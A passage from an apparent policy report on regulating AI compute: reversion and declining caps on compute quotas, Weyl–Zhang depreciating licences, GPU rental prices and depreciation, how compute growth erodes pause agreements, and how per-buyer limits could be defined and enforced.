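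Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days.

These small differences decided which teams got a lot of compute. The ministry raised its support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of the year to about 1,000 in the second. It valued six months' rent at about 40 billion won per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, a Korean account of the ministry's briefing. If each team gets 1,000 chips, that is about 9,000 won per GPU-hour, or a little over $6, close to market rents at the time. Each remaining team would then receive about 4.4 million GPU-hours, and Motif would receive none. A rule that reduced a team's chips in proportion to its score would have made the exact ranking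 less important.

The survivors don't have much certainty either. In August the ministry had still not decided how to score the third round. By 30 September the government was reconsidering whether to hold the final review and thinking about a separate project to build a frontier model (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry said it had not decided to end the existing project, and the science minister said that project would continue alongside any new effort.

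In theory, renewal by performance can work well. *Limited-Tenure Concessions for Collective Goods*, by Querou, Tomini and Costello, shows that if people can renew a time-limited right only by contributing enough to a public good, they may contribute as much as is best for society. A regulator can apply this most easily when it can measure the contribution. For example, it could renew a compute quota if the holder had published certain results or passed a safety test announced at the start of the term. Basing renewal on which lab has the best model invites the kind of dispute South Korea has had.

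### Declining ceilings and reversion

A regulator can also reduce large holdings gradually. Under a declining ceiling, the maximum share one company may hold falls on a published schedule. Under reversion, part of every holding returns to the regulator each year for resale. If the reversion rate is r, a company that buys nothing back has (1 − r)^t of its holding left after t years. At 20% a year, that is 51% after three years and 33% after five.

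Suppose a lab starts with 40 units out of a constant total of 100. The table compares 20% reversion with a ceiling that falls by 4 units a year.

| After | Most it can hold under the ceiling | Reversion, if it buys nothing back | Reversion, if it buys everything back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| 3 years | 28 | 20.5 | 40 |
| 5 years | 20 | 13.1 | 40 |

A rich lab can keep all 40 units under reversion by outbidding everyone else for 8 of them each year. Reversion raises public money and makes foreclosure expensive, but doesn't prevent it. The ceiling does, because the lab can't hold more than 20 units after five years, however much it bids.

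Reversion can be harder on small companies. The ceiling would not affect a lab with 5 units, but under reversion the lab would have to buy back one unit in the first year to stay the same size. If it could not afford to buy any back, it would have 1.6 units after five years, and a richer company might have bought the rest. Reversion without a per-buyer limit could therefore concentrate compute. A regulator could exempt the smallest holdings, but large companies would then have a reason to split theirs to qualify.

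If a ceiling is used alone, the large lab must sell 4 units every year, and buyers who know this can wait for a low price. If the permits have no end date, the lab also keeps the proceeds, even if it got the permits for free.

The two rules work better together. In the first year, reversion reduces the lab's 40 units to 32, and under the ceiling it can buy back at most 4. The next year, reversion leaves it with 28.8, and it can buy back 3.2. In this example, reversion always takes the lab below the new ceiling, so the lab is never forced to sell. The public receives the money when the returned units are sold.

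### Weyl and Zhang's depreciating licence

Ordinary reversion puts only the returned units up for sale. The economists Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang propose a licence that puts the whole holding up for sale each time, while the holder keeps a claim on most of its value. They write the reversion rate as τ.

At each auction, the government owns a share τ of the licence and the current holder owns the rest. The holder and any other buyers bid for the whole licence, and the highest bidder wins at a price equal to the second-highest bid. If the holder wins, it pays the government τ times that price. If a newcomer wins, it pays the full price, and the government and the former holder split it according to their shares.

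Suppose the rate is 20%, the holder bids 12 and a newcomer bids 10. The holder keeps the licence and pays 2. If the newcomer bids 15 instead, it pays 12 for the licence; the former holder receives 9.60 and the government receives 2.40.

The holder has a reason to bid more than the licence is worth to it, because its own bid may set the price it receives if it loses. Weyl and Zhang show that its best bid, m, satisfies

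m − u = (1 − τ) × (1 − F(m)) / f(m)

Here u is the licence's value to the holder, F(m) is the chance that a buyer values it at less than m, and f(m) measures how common it is for a buyer to value it at about m. All these values exclude the part that is the same for everyone. The larger τ is, the less the holder gains from a high sale price, so it bids closer to its true value. But a larger τ also discourages investment. If τ is 20%, the holder will spend no more than 80 cents to add a dollar to the licence's value, because a fifth of any improvement goes to the government through a higher price.

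In the next table, the licence is worth 4 to its holder, and the only buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The cost of each further improvement rises steadily, as in Weyl and Zhang's numerical example.

| Reversion rate | Holder's bid | Gains from reallocation lost | Gains from investment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (permanent licence) | 7.00 | 25% | 0% |
| 20% | 6.67 | 20% | 4% |
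| 50% | 6.00 | 11% | 25% |
| 100% (short rental) | 4.00 | 0% | 100% |

Weyl and Zhang prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best rate is between 0% and 100%. At 0%, a permanent holder invests until the last dollar it spends just pays for itself, so investing slightly less does very little harm. It also turns away buyers who value the licence much more than it does, so making it bid slightly lower does real good. At 100%, a short-term renter doesn't invest at all, so giving it even a small stake in the future brings a large improvement.

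### Choosing the rate

The best rate is much harder to establish. In Weyl and Zhang's numerical example it is about 34% per period and raises total value by around 2%, but they call these numbers illustrative.

*Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) describes an earlier version of the proposal, which has no auction. The holder names its own price, pays a yearly tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Weyl and Zhang calibrated their model to markets in which about 5% of assets change hands each year, roughly the figure for American factories. The best tax rate ranged from 1.5% to 7.6%, depending mainly on how much of an asset's value came from investment. A rate of 2.5% raised total value by about 4% in their main case. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a tax rate of half the rate at which similar assets already change hands.

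By that rule, a 20% reversion rate would suit a market in which 40% of quotas changed hands each year. Compute quotas might trade that often, since some labs quadruple their use in a year, but nobody has observed a market in them. For spectrum, Milgrom and colleagues suggested 10–20% a year.

The rate matters most for slow projects. If an investment takes n periods to pay off, the holder keeps only (1 − τ)^(n+1) of the benefit, because it pays a higher price at every auction until then. With yearly auctions and an improvement that took three years, the holder would keep 41% of the benefit at a rate of 20% and 90% at a rate of 2.5%. Weyl and Zhang suggest the rate could start low and rise later for assets that need heavy investment at first.

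Their model fits a fishery better than a compute permit in this respect. A fishing company that protects the fish stock makes the licence more valuable to future holders, but a permit to run chips doesn't become more valuable when its holder builds a data centre. The lab instead risks the usefulness of its own buildings and software. Weyl and Zhang find that such private investments, and the costs of changing holders, tend to lower the best rate but don't reduce it to zero.

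The government should also expect to raise less money overall than it would from selling permanent licences, because companies pay less at the start for a permit that shrinks. This may not hold if few companies compete in the first sale and more join later, as could happen with compute. Reversion makes buying less risky for a newcomer, because it pays less later if permits lose value.

### Objections to depreciating licences

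A lab could lose its whole quota in the middle of a training run. Holding auctions every few years would make this less likely. Milgrom and colleagues describe "foothold auctions" every three years, in which a holder facing 10% annual depreciation would pay only about 30% of the price to keep its licence, or receive about 70% if it lost. Weyl and Zhang would also consider letting the holder match the winning bid. They would not let the holder withdraw its own bid, because it could then bid as high as it liked without risking having to sell.

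A bigger problem for compute is that Weyl and Zhang assume the highest bidder is the best user. A dominant lab could use the auctions to buy a smaller rival's entire quota and shut the rival down, which it couldn't do if only a fifth were on sale. The self-assessed version is more dangerous, because the dominant lab could force a sale at any time. Weyl and Zhang acknowledge that they leave out effects on outsiders, and suggest subsidising some bids and taxing others. For compute, a holding limit that also applied in these auctions would be simpler.

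The auctions could also fail because too few companies bid. Weyl and Zhang assume new buyers each time, and accept that their conclusions may not hold when the same few companies keep bidding against each other. Frontier compute has only a handful of large buyers, so this would probably happen. If none of them bid for the others' quotas, the second-highest bid would be close to zero, and so would the payments to the government. A reserve price would recover some of the money but would not bring in a new company.

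Their model is also limited for compute because it covers a single asset, while a frontier lab needs many permits at once and may have little use for only half of them. They also warn that depreciating licences could disrupt rental markets, because it is hard to rent out something that may soon belong to someone else. The regulator would have to decide whether a lab renting chips could finish its lease after the quota changed hands.

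Weyl and Zhang concede that ordinary fixed terms are simpler and may sometimes be better for that reason. Even then, they would leave the old holder a small stake when the term ends. With a 10% stake, a lab that lost its quota in the next auction would receive a tenth of the price, so it would have some reason to keep investing until the last day.

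## Keeping quotas useful when chips lose value quickly

The earlier examples of reversion kept the total at 100 units. Actual total compute grows so fast that a lab that buys no new chips loses about 60% of its share in a year, three times what a 20% reversion rate would take. Who gets the chips can still matter, because people use "depreciation" for several different losses, and a total cap would slow some of them.

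### Five kinds of loss

Suppose a lab has a permanent quota for 1,000 H100s. Some of the chips will break (wear), and the others may earn less as faster chips arrive (economic depreciation). The quota will also become a smaller share of the world's compute as other companies install more (dilution). Any hour a chip stands idle can't be recovered. But algorithmic progress lowers the amount of compute that a given ability requires, so the same 1,000 chips can train or run a more capable model than before.

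Chips can fall as a share of world compute without earning less rent. In 2026, a lab's H100s made up a shrinking share of world compute while the rent they could earn went up.

Chips seem to wear out slowly. In late 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100 chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. Nvidia has an interest in saying its chips last, and her remark doesn't show how many A100s have failed. But companies were still renting A100s in late 2026, so wear is unlikely to determine the value of a quota that lasts two or three years.

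Idle hours are a bigger expense. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for a week wastes 16.8 million GPU-hours, worth about $55 million at early September 2026 rents. Quota holders can recover some of that loss by subletting, if the quota allows it. One server broker expected AI companies to rent out their clusters between training runs, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper summarising The Information's reporting.

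The evidence on algorithmic progress is less direct. World Journal also relays a TechCrunch report from early December that GPU rents had stayed fairly stable while token prices fell. If a chip costs about the same to rent and its output sells for less, either each GPU-hour is producing more tokens or the sellers are accepting lower profits. Newer chips explain part of any increase in output, so token prices don't show how much better software contributed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to any rule based on compute.

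Better software loosens a total cap, as noted earlier, but matters less for a per-buyer limit. If every lab needs half as many chips for the same result, their relative positions don't change. An improvement that one lab keeps secret does change them. Suppose a lab with 20% of all compute finds a way to do its work with a third of the chips, and nobody else knows how. Its 20% then does as much as 60% would have done before, which is 43% of the new effective total, but its share under a limit that counts chips is still 20%.

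### How fast a fixed holding shrinks

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches buyers in large numbers.

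If chip sales grow at a steady rate and chips last, the installed stock eventually grows at the same rate. A New York Times article quoted in *Weekly* (2026), a chip-industry newsletter, also forecast that the number of AI chips in data centres would double about every nine months. At that rate, chips sold in the last two years make up 84% of all chips ever sold. This fits Epoch AI's observation that recent shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

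If a lab starts with a share s, total compute multiplies by g each year and the reversion rate is r, then the lab's share after t years is

s × ((1 − r)/g)^t

provided that it buys nothing more. Doubling every nine months makes g about 2.52. The table shows what happens to a lab that starts with 20% of all compute, depending on whether its quota is for a fixed amount or for a share of whatever exists.

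| After | Fixed amount | Fixed amount, 20% reversion | Share of the total | Share of the total, 20% reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.9% | 6.3% | 20% | 16% |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 2.0% | 20% | 12.8% |
| 3 years | 1.3% | 0.6% | 20% | 10.2% |

Reversion adds little to the decline of a quota set as a fixed amount of compute. After two years, growth in the total has already cut the lab's share from 20% to 3.1%, and reversion lowers it to 2.0%. If the quota is set as a share of the total, growth doesn't reduce it, and the lab keeps its 20% until the regulator takes some back.

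A lab with a shrinking share can still have more compute every year. If the total starts at 100 units, it reaches 252 after one year and 635 after two. A lab with a 20% share and 20% reversion would go from 20 units to 40 and then to 81. It would have to buy the additional chips, but its quota would allow it to run them.

### What a delay costs

Dilution reduces a lab's share of compute even if its chips earn as much as ever, while economic depreciation reduces what the chips earn. Suppose a chip brings in $100 in its first year and 40% less each year after that. A three-year right to use it is worth 100 + 60 + 36 = $196, ignoring interest and running costs. The first year accounts for 51% of this value and the last for 18%.

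The winner can therefore lose much of what it paid for if an auction runs late or a losing bidder goes to court. The next table shows how much of the $196 is lost, assuming the chips sit idle during the delay. In the middle column, the right ends on its original date, and in the last column, the regulator extends it so that the winner still gets three full years.

| Delay | Value lost if the end date stays the same | Value lost if the winner still gets three years |
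|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 20% |
| 1 year | 51% | 40% |
| 2 years | 82% | 64% |

An extension helps, but it adds months at the end, when the chip earns least. A chip tied up for nine years, about as long as NextWave's spectrum licences, would by then earn only about 1% of its original income.

Delay costs much less when chips lose value more slowly. If earnings fell by 10% a year, the same three-year right would be worth $271, and a one-year delay would reduce that by 10% with an extension or 37% without one. How much a regulator should worry about delay therefore depends on whether a 40% annual decline is realistic.

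### The dispute over how long chips last

Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes concerns company accounts. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, usually in equal amounts (straight-line depreciation). If it spends $6 billion and assumes a six-year life, it records a cost of $1 billion a year. With a three-year life it would record $2 billion, so the longer assumption adds $1 billion to reported profit in each of the first three years.

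The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. Meta, for example, had lengthened the assumed life from three years to five and a half. Burry estimated that such changes would understate depreciation by $176 billion through 2028.

*Depreciation* (2025), a blog post by David Rosenthal, who was at Nvidia in its first months, supports the same worry with the older case of Bitcoin mining. Miners spread the cost of their machines over five years, although one estimate put the machines' economic life at 16 months. More power-efficient machines kept arriving, and the old ones soon earned too little. Rosenthal expected the same mismatch in AI hardware, and repeated the argument in *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026). If a chip's earnings do fall 40% a year, it makes 82% of its six-year income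 in the first three years, by which time straight-line accounting has recorded only half its cost.

The comparison with Bitcoin is imperfect because the Bitcoin network pays out a set number of coins in each period, regardless of how many machines compete for them. Each new machine takes income directly from the old ones. But demand for AI compute can grow along with supply. An H100 can do just as much work after someone else installs a faster chip, and whether it earns less depends on how much work buyers want done.

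### What happened to the rents of older chips

Demand for H100s was strong in 2026. A shortage pushed rents up, and some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis also points out that higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life, because it stays profitable for longer.

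Hourly rents followed a similar pattern in September, when the four-year-old H100 cost about half as much to rent as a B200, according to Ornn data reported in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the high demand as evidence that the company's chips are durable assets. But a longer series in Sarı (2026), *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, groups the advertised prices of 17 models by age and shows that the oldest group lost value throughout the boom.

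| Chips and type of price | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100, cloud rental (정) | $2.69 (August 2026) | $3.28 (September 2026) |
| Released 2024 or later, advertised (Sarı) | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
| Released 2020–2023, advertised (Sarı) | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
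| Older chips, advertised (Sarı) | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |

The oldest group's rent fell by 40% in 25 months, or about 22% a year, which is well short of 40% a year. Rents for the middle group, which includes the H100 and the A100, rose by 19% but fell from 64% to 29% of the newest chips' rent. Part of this relative drop comes from a change in which chips were on offer, because hardly anyone could rent a Blackwell chip in October 2024. The pattern still makes sense, because newer chips reduced what older ones could earn relative to the best available, while the shortage raised almost all rents.

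The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz compared chip rents in October with a schedule that falls in a straight line to zero over six years. Rents for every chip model it tracked were 9% to 143% above the schedule, Asianet Newsable reported. The six-year life that Burry criticised therefore looked cautious at the time, although a shortage can make any assumption about chip lifetimes look better than it is.

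Rents have softened since, but those of older chips did not fall first. The head of Featherless AI, which runs AI models for customers, said he had agreed three- to five-year leases on two kinds of Blackwell chip at up to 20% below October's average, according to NOWnews. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rent fell by 5.7% while rents for the older H100 and H200 rose, EconoTimes reported in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week is weak evidence, and measures of rent disagree for both the H100 and the B200. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the H100's advertised rent in mid-October at $3.53 an hour, 29% above the price in actual deals.

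The claim that AI chips lose most of their value within two or three years was therefore wrong for the H100 up to late 2026. It could still turn out to be right if supply catches up with demand. A regulator can't know whether chips will hold their value, so a scheme should work in both cases.

### Why a total cap would keep old chips valuable

The cap would also change how quickly chips lose value. Suppose a government limits total compute in H100-equivalents, the cap is tight, and users will pay $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent. An owner that wants to install a new chip must first switch off old ones with the same computing power. The swap adds no compute to sell, so the owner saves only electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100, including servers and cooling, costs about $980 a year. Even a replacement that used no power would save no more than that, a small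 fraction of the price of a new AI chip. Owners would therefore keep their H100s running until they broke.

If demand kept growing, the rent for those H100s would rise. Economic depreciation would almost stop, and wear would become the main limit on a chip's life.

A cap on the number of chips would instead make owners eager to scrap their older chips. An owner with one permit could use it for an H100 earning $3 an hour or for a chip 2.3 times as powerful earning $6.90, a difference of about $34,000 a year. The unit of the cap therefore affects how long owners keep their chips as well as how much compute the cap allows.

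China may show what happens to a market when old chips stay scarce, since American export controls restrict its access to new ones. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that A100, H100 and H200 prices there were rising together. It cites an offer to sell an H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, when the highest monthly rent for such a server in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan. A buyer would need 40 months of that rent to recover the price, before paying for electricity. But the sale price was a single quote, SMM doesn't attribute the prices to export controls, and old chips became more expensive in other countries too.

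A tight cap would also slow dilution. The next table shows what share of the total a fixed amount makes up after two years if it started at 20%.

| Growth of total compute per year | Share without reversion | Share with 20% reversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12.8% |
| 1.5-fold | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| 2-fold | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| 2.5-fold (the recent rate) | 3.1% | 2.0% |

A government that caps compute tightly can't rely on rapid turnover to correct a bad allocation. If the total stops growing, today's largest holders stay the largest until something other than growth reduces their share.

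### How growing compute wears out an agreement

Letting compute grow has a drawback if the scheme is meant to slow AI down. Li Gan, whose model of safety research came up earlier, studies this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In Gan's scenario, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months, but they keep adding chips. One country is six months behind the other, and Gan asks how long it would need to catch up if it secretly resumed its research.

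The follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying gets slower as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stands still, a simple version of the model gives the follower's catch-up time as

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

Here G is the gap in capability, δ is the fraction of it that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Gan chooses values so that catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, which makes δG/a about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. As in Gan's model of safety research, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a year, the follower has four times as much compute and its own research is twice as fast. This halves δG/a and shortens the catch-up time to about 8.2 months.

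In the full model, which also lets research accelerate as AI improves, the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two, even though both countries have complied and the gap between them hasn't changed. The leader then has less time to notice a secret programme and respond, so deterring one takes more inspections. Gan finds that both countries would pay for enough inspections only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the agreement holds until month 18.9 of the planned 36. It would last only until month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months, but until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much.

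Gan presents these dates as illustrations because he chose how much each country values winning and avoiding disaster. Inspections in the model have only a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time, which is just enough to deter cheating. In the model, being overtaken even briefly is also a serious loss, although the original leader would still reach expert-level AI first.

The direction of the result depends less on these choices. A safeguard designed for the amount of compute at the start of an agreement becomes weaker as compute grows. If a total cap also stopped that growth, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. The agreement between countries would be more durable, but within each country, a quota for a fixed amount of compute would no longer shrink automatically as a share of the total.

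### Whether short-lived chips can give a lasting advantage

The argument for worrying less about allocation is that the largest clusters lose their lead quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a cluster that sets the record has about 9% of the record holder's power two years later. Sites built for SpaceX, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record. Chips are also replaced quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%. A company that had bought every H100 would have had to buy B300s as well to keep its lead.

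When chips lose value quickly, most of the compute that will matter in two years hasn't been built yet. Complicated limits on today's chips could therefore do more harm than a regulator's mistake would.

But the benefits of using chips outlast the chips. A lab can run a trained model on any suitable hardware, use the revenue to buy newer chips, and keep what it learned from failed experiments. Suppose chips last only one year, lab A starts with 60% of the compute and lab B has the rest, and each spends everything it earns on the next year's compute. If both earn the same per unit of compute, A keeps its 60% share indefinitely, even though all the chips are replaced every year. If A's better models let it earn 20% more per unit than B, its share rises to 64% after one year, 68% after two and 72% after three.

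Large labs also hold on to compute through contracts. SemiAnalysis describes four- to five-year leases, mostly by AI labs, on clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more. When the labs' leases on older H100s and H200s ended, they renewed them, which kept those chips from smaller buyers. Frequent hardware changes don't open the market much if the same few companies have first claim on both new and old chips.

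How long a lead lasts depends on how much compute rivals have. Gan's model is about countries, but it gives a rough idea. A follower that is six months behind and has very little compute of its own takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even without copying anything. If the leader doesn't stop, the weaker follower may never catch up. The leader could cut the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to less than 1% and still stay ahead.

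These numbers come from assumptions about the follower, not measurements of real labs, but they suggest that an advantage fades quickly only when competitors have plenty of compute. Rapid chip turnover is therefore a poor reason to drop per-buyer limits, because it corrects mistakes best when several labs can afford the next generation of chips.

### Selling short rights, and selling them often

When chips lose value quickly, companies give up little by accepting short-term rights. A three-year right to a chip is worth 78% as much as a permanent one if the chip loses 40% of its value each year, but only 27% as much if it loses 10%. A tight cap that keeps old chips valuable would therefore make companies care more about renewal, and the regulator would have to offer them more security before they would build data centres.

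Sales also need to be frequent. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the regulator sells permits for new chips once a year, then by each sale, the chips that arrived since the last one make up 60% of total compute. With quarterly sales, the figure is 21%. Google's internal market reassigns chips every minute or so, but a government doesn't need to reassign them that often, and a 90-day training run couldn't work if it did.

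Rights can also be too short. SemiAnalysis reported that in the spring of 2026, buyers had to wait until June or July for new Blackwell machines, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. If a company won a six-month permit and then had to order its chips, the permit could expire before they arrived. A regulator could sell one-year rights every quarter, each starting six months after the sale, which would give winners time to find chips and courts time to hear complaints. If a dispute was still unresolved on the starting date, the previous holder could keep using the compute so that it didn't sit idle, and pay rent into a fund for whoever won the case.

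### Stating quotas and limits as shares

When a quota is a fixed amount of compute, nobody chooses how fast the holder's share of the total shrinks. The rate depends on how many chips TSMC makes and how strict the cap is. At recent growth rates, a small university laboratory with 1% of the total would have less than 0.2% after two years. If growth stopped, a dominant company would keep its whole share. If quotas are stated as shares, the regulator can decide how fast each kind of holder's share should shrink.

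They also leave less room for newcomers unless the regulator makes other changes. When quotas are fixed amounts, all of the growth is available for sale, and after a year that growth makes up 60% of total compute. If companies instead hold shares that add up to 100%, the only compute for sale is what they return. At a 20% reversion rate, they would keep four-fifths of the growth without bidding for it. The reversion rate would have to be about 60% to leave as much for newcomers as fixed amounts do. A regulator that moves to shares should therefore raise the rate or sell the shares for a year at a time.

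Per-buyer limits need regular updating for the same reason. If a regulator sets a limit at 20% of today's compute and writes it into law as a number of chips, the limit will equal about 8% of the total a year later and could prevent any company from training a frontier model. If the regulator recalculated the limit every quarter, it would fall only from 20% to 16% of the total before each update.

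The EU's AI Act shows how easily a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, while the Act allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for them. The largest known training run in mid-2026 used 50 times the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers include a way to update such thresholds from the start, and replace the measure itself if it stops working.

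Compute regulators would probably need to account for both the number of chips and their speed. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, by Epoch AI's estimate, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. A limit based only on the number of chips would have missed part of that growth.

### Giving newcomers access to current chips

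Large companies that have to return part of their compute will want to return their least valuable chips. Suppose a lab has 50 H100s that rent for $3.28 an hour each and 50 B200s that rent for $6.75. If the rule is to give back 20% of its chips, the lab can return 20 H100s. These account for only 13% of its chips' total rental value, and the newcomer that receives them gets none of the newer generation. The regulator could instead require the lab to return 20% of each generation, or 10 of each.

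A scheme that trades permits rather than chips avoids this problem, since a newcomer can use its permit for any hardware. The newcomer still has to find a supplier, and Nvidia and the large cloud companies tend to serve established customers first. In a shortage, the regulator may need to reserve part of each new generation of chips for permit holders without a supplier, or buy chips itself and lease them out.

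Newcomers won't always want the latest chips, though. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest models run best on Nvidia's newest systems, but that H100s can still offer the best value for some training. A company that mainly trains small models might do better with 2,000 old chips than with 1,000 new ones. The regulator could sell both at separate prices and let each bidder choose.

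## Making the limits hold: ownership, renting, borders and enforcement

A regulator that sets a per-buyer limit has to decide which chips belong to which buyer. This is often unclear, because cloud companies own most of the chips, rent many of them to developers and hold shares in some of those developers.

### Who counts as one buyer

Microsoft invests in OpenAI, rents it compute and sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights. It also rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models. Heim, Fist and colleagues warned in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that such close ties make oversight harder.

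In RGGI's carbon auctions, companies share one limit if one owns more than 20% of another. Under the same rule for compute, Microsoft and OpenAI would have counted as one buyer in October 2025, but Google and Anthropic would have counted as two. Google DeepMind had 26% and Anthropic had 19% of the compute that the five developers in Epoch AI's data were using at the end of 2025. A 40% limit would have restricted them only if the regulator had combined their shares, which total 45%.

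Shareholding is a rough guide to control. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI but did not control it. A company's main chip supplier may have more power over it than a shareholder does.

The regulator must also choose between counting the chips a company owns and counting the chips it uses. Suppose a scheme covers 100 units of compute and the limit is 30. A cloud company owns 45 units. It uses 15 itself and rents 25 to a lab and 5 to small customers. The lab rents another 10 units elsewhere.

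| What the regulator counts | Cloud company | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 45 | 0 |
| Chips used | 15 | 35 |
| Chips used, if the two are one buyer | 50 together | 50 together |

A limit on owners would force the cloud company to sell chips but would not restrict the lab. If the limit applied to users instead, the lab would have to give up 5 units, and the cloud company could still refuse to renew its lease. A regulator worried about both kinds of power needs both limits, but the limit on owners can be looser if cloud companies actually rent to anyone.

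### A test for affiliates, leases and exclusive contracts

American export rules already contain parts of a workable test. Under the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a company could import a small number of chips each year without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) counted a buyer's purchases from all sellers towards its ultimate parent company's limit.

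A rule from November 2026 on renting chips remotely covers more arrangements. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it applies to compute that a data centre provides "to or for" a company from China or another restricted country. This includes compute that a middleman uses to train models for such a company. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use.

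A per-buyer limit could charge each GPU-hour to the company that decides what the chip does, with these additions:

1. Companies share one limit if one owns more than 20% of another, can appoint its directors or can veto its compute purchases, or if they have agreed to bid together.
2. A lease counts in full from its first day, whether or not the customer uses the chips. On-demand rental counts as the customer uses it.
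3. If a developer can stop a cloud company from renting spare chips to its rivals, those chips count against the developer. If a cloud company can stop a developer from renting elsewhere, the developer's hours count against both.
4. If a contractor trains or runs models for someone else, the hours count against the customer.
5. A company that won't disclose its owners or main customers can't buy more compute until it does.

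Some hours would count against two companies under the third rule. This is reasonable for a limit on power, but a total cap should count each chip only once.

The hardest case is a model that a cloud company runs for its own customers, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude. If the computing hours counted only against Amazon's limit, Anthropic could move the work of serving its customers to Amazon and use its own whole limit for training. It seems better to count the hours against Anthropic, which earns money from the model and can withdraw it. The developer of an openly available model can do neither, so those hours should count against the company running it.

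Any exemption for existing leases also needs an end date, because some of them, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX, run for years.

### Ways around a limit

Cloud companies' billing records are the easiest place to look for violations because they show who pays, how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep such records for regulators, verify who their customers are and cut off those that break the rules.

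Each cloud company has records only of its own sales. If the limit is 100 million GPU-hours a year and a lab rents 60 million from each of three clouds, no company's records show the lab over the limit. The regulator has to collect and add up all three figures to find that the lab has rented 180 million.

| Way around the limit | How it might show | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Renting instead of owning | Cloud bills exceed the use a company has declared | Count hours by user, across all clouds |
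| Front companies | Small buyers share owners, lenders or staff with a large one, or resell everything to it | Check who owns and funds each buyer; punish the company that benefits |
| Splitting a training run | Several runs fall just below a threshold, and each continues from the last | Count a buyer's total compute over a year |
| Moving abroad | Chip imports and power use rise at a company's foreign sites | Apply the limit to the whole corporate group worldwide; agree on common rules with other governments |
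| Distributed training | Someone buys chips that don't appear at any registered site | Register chips, reward whistleblowers and inspect suspected sites |
| Hoarding permits | A company keeps unused permits while prices are high | Count unused permits towards the limit and make them expire |

Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work. A per-buyer limit avoids this problem if it counts every hour of chip use, whatever the chip is doing. Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool, but would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use.

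Billing records also leave out chips that companies own and run themselves. To track those, a regulator needs a registry in which manufacturers record each sale and owners report when they move, resell or scrap a chip. The Diffusion Framework would have required approved data-centre companies to report the chips at each site twice a year. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

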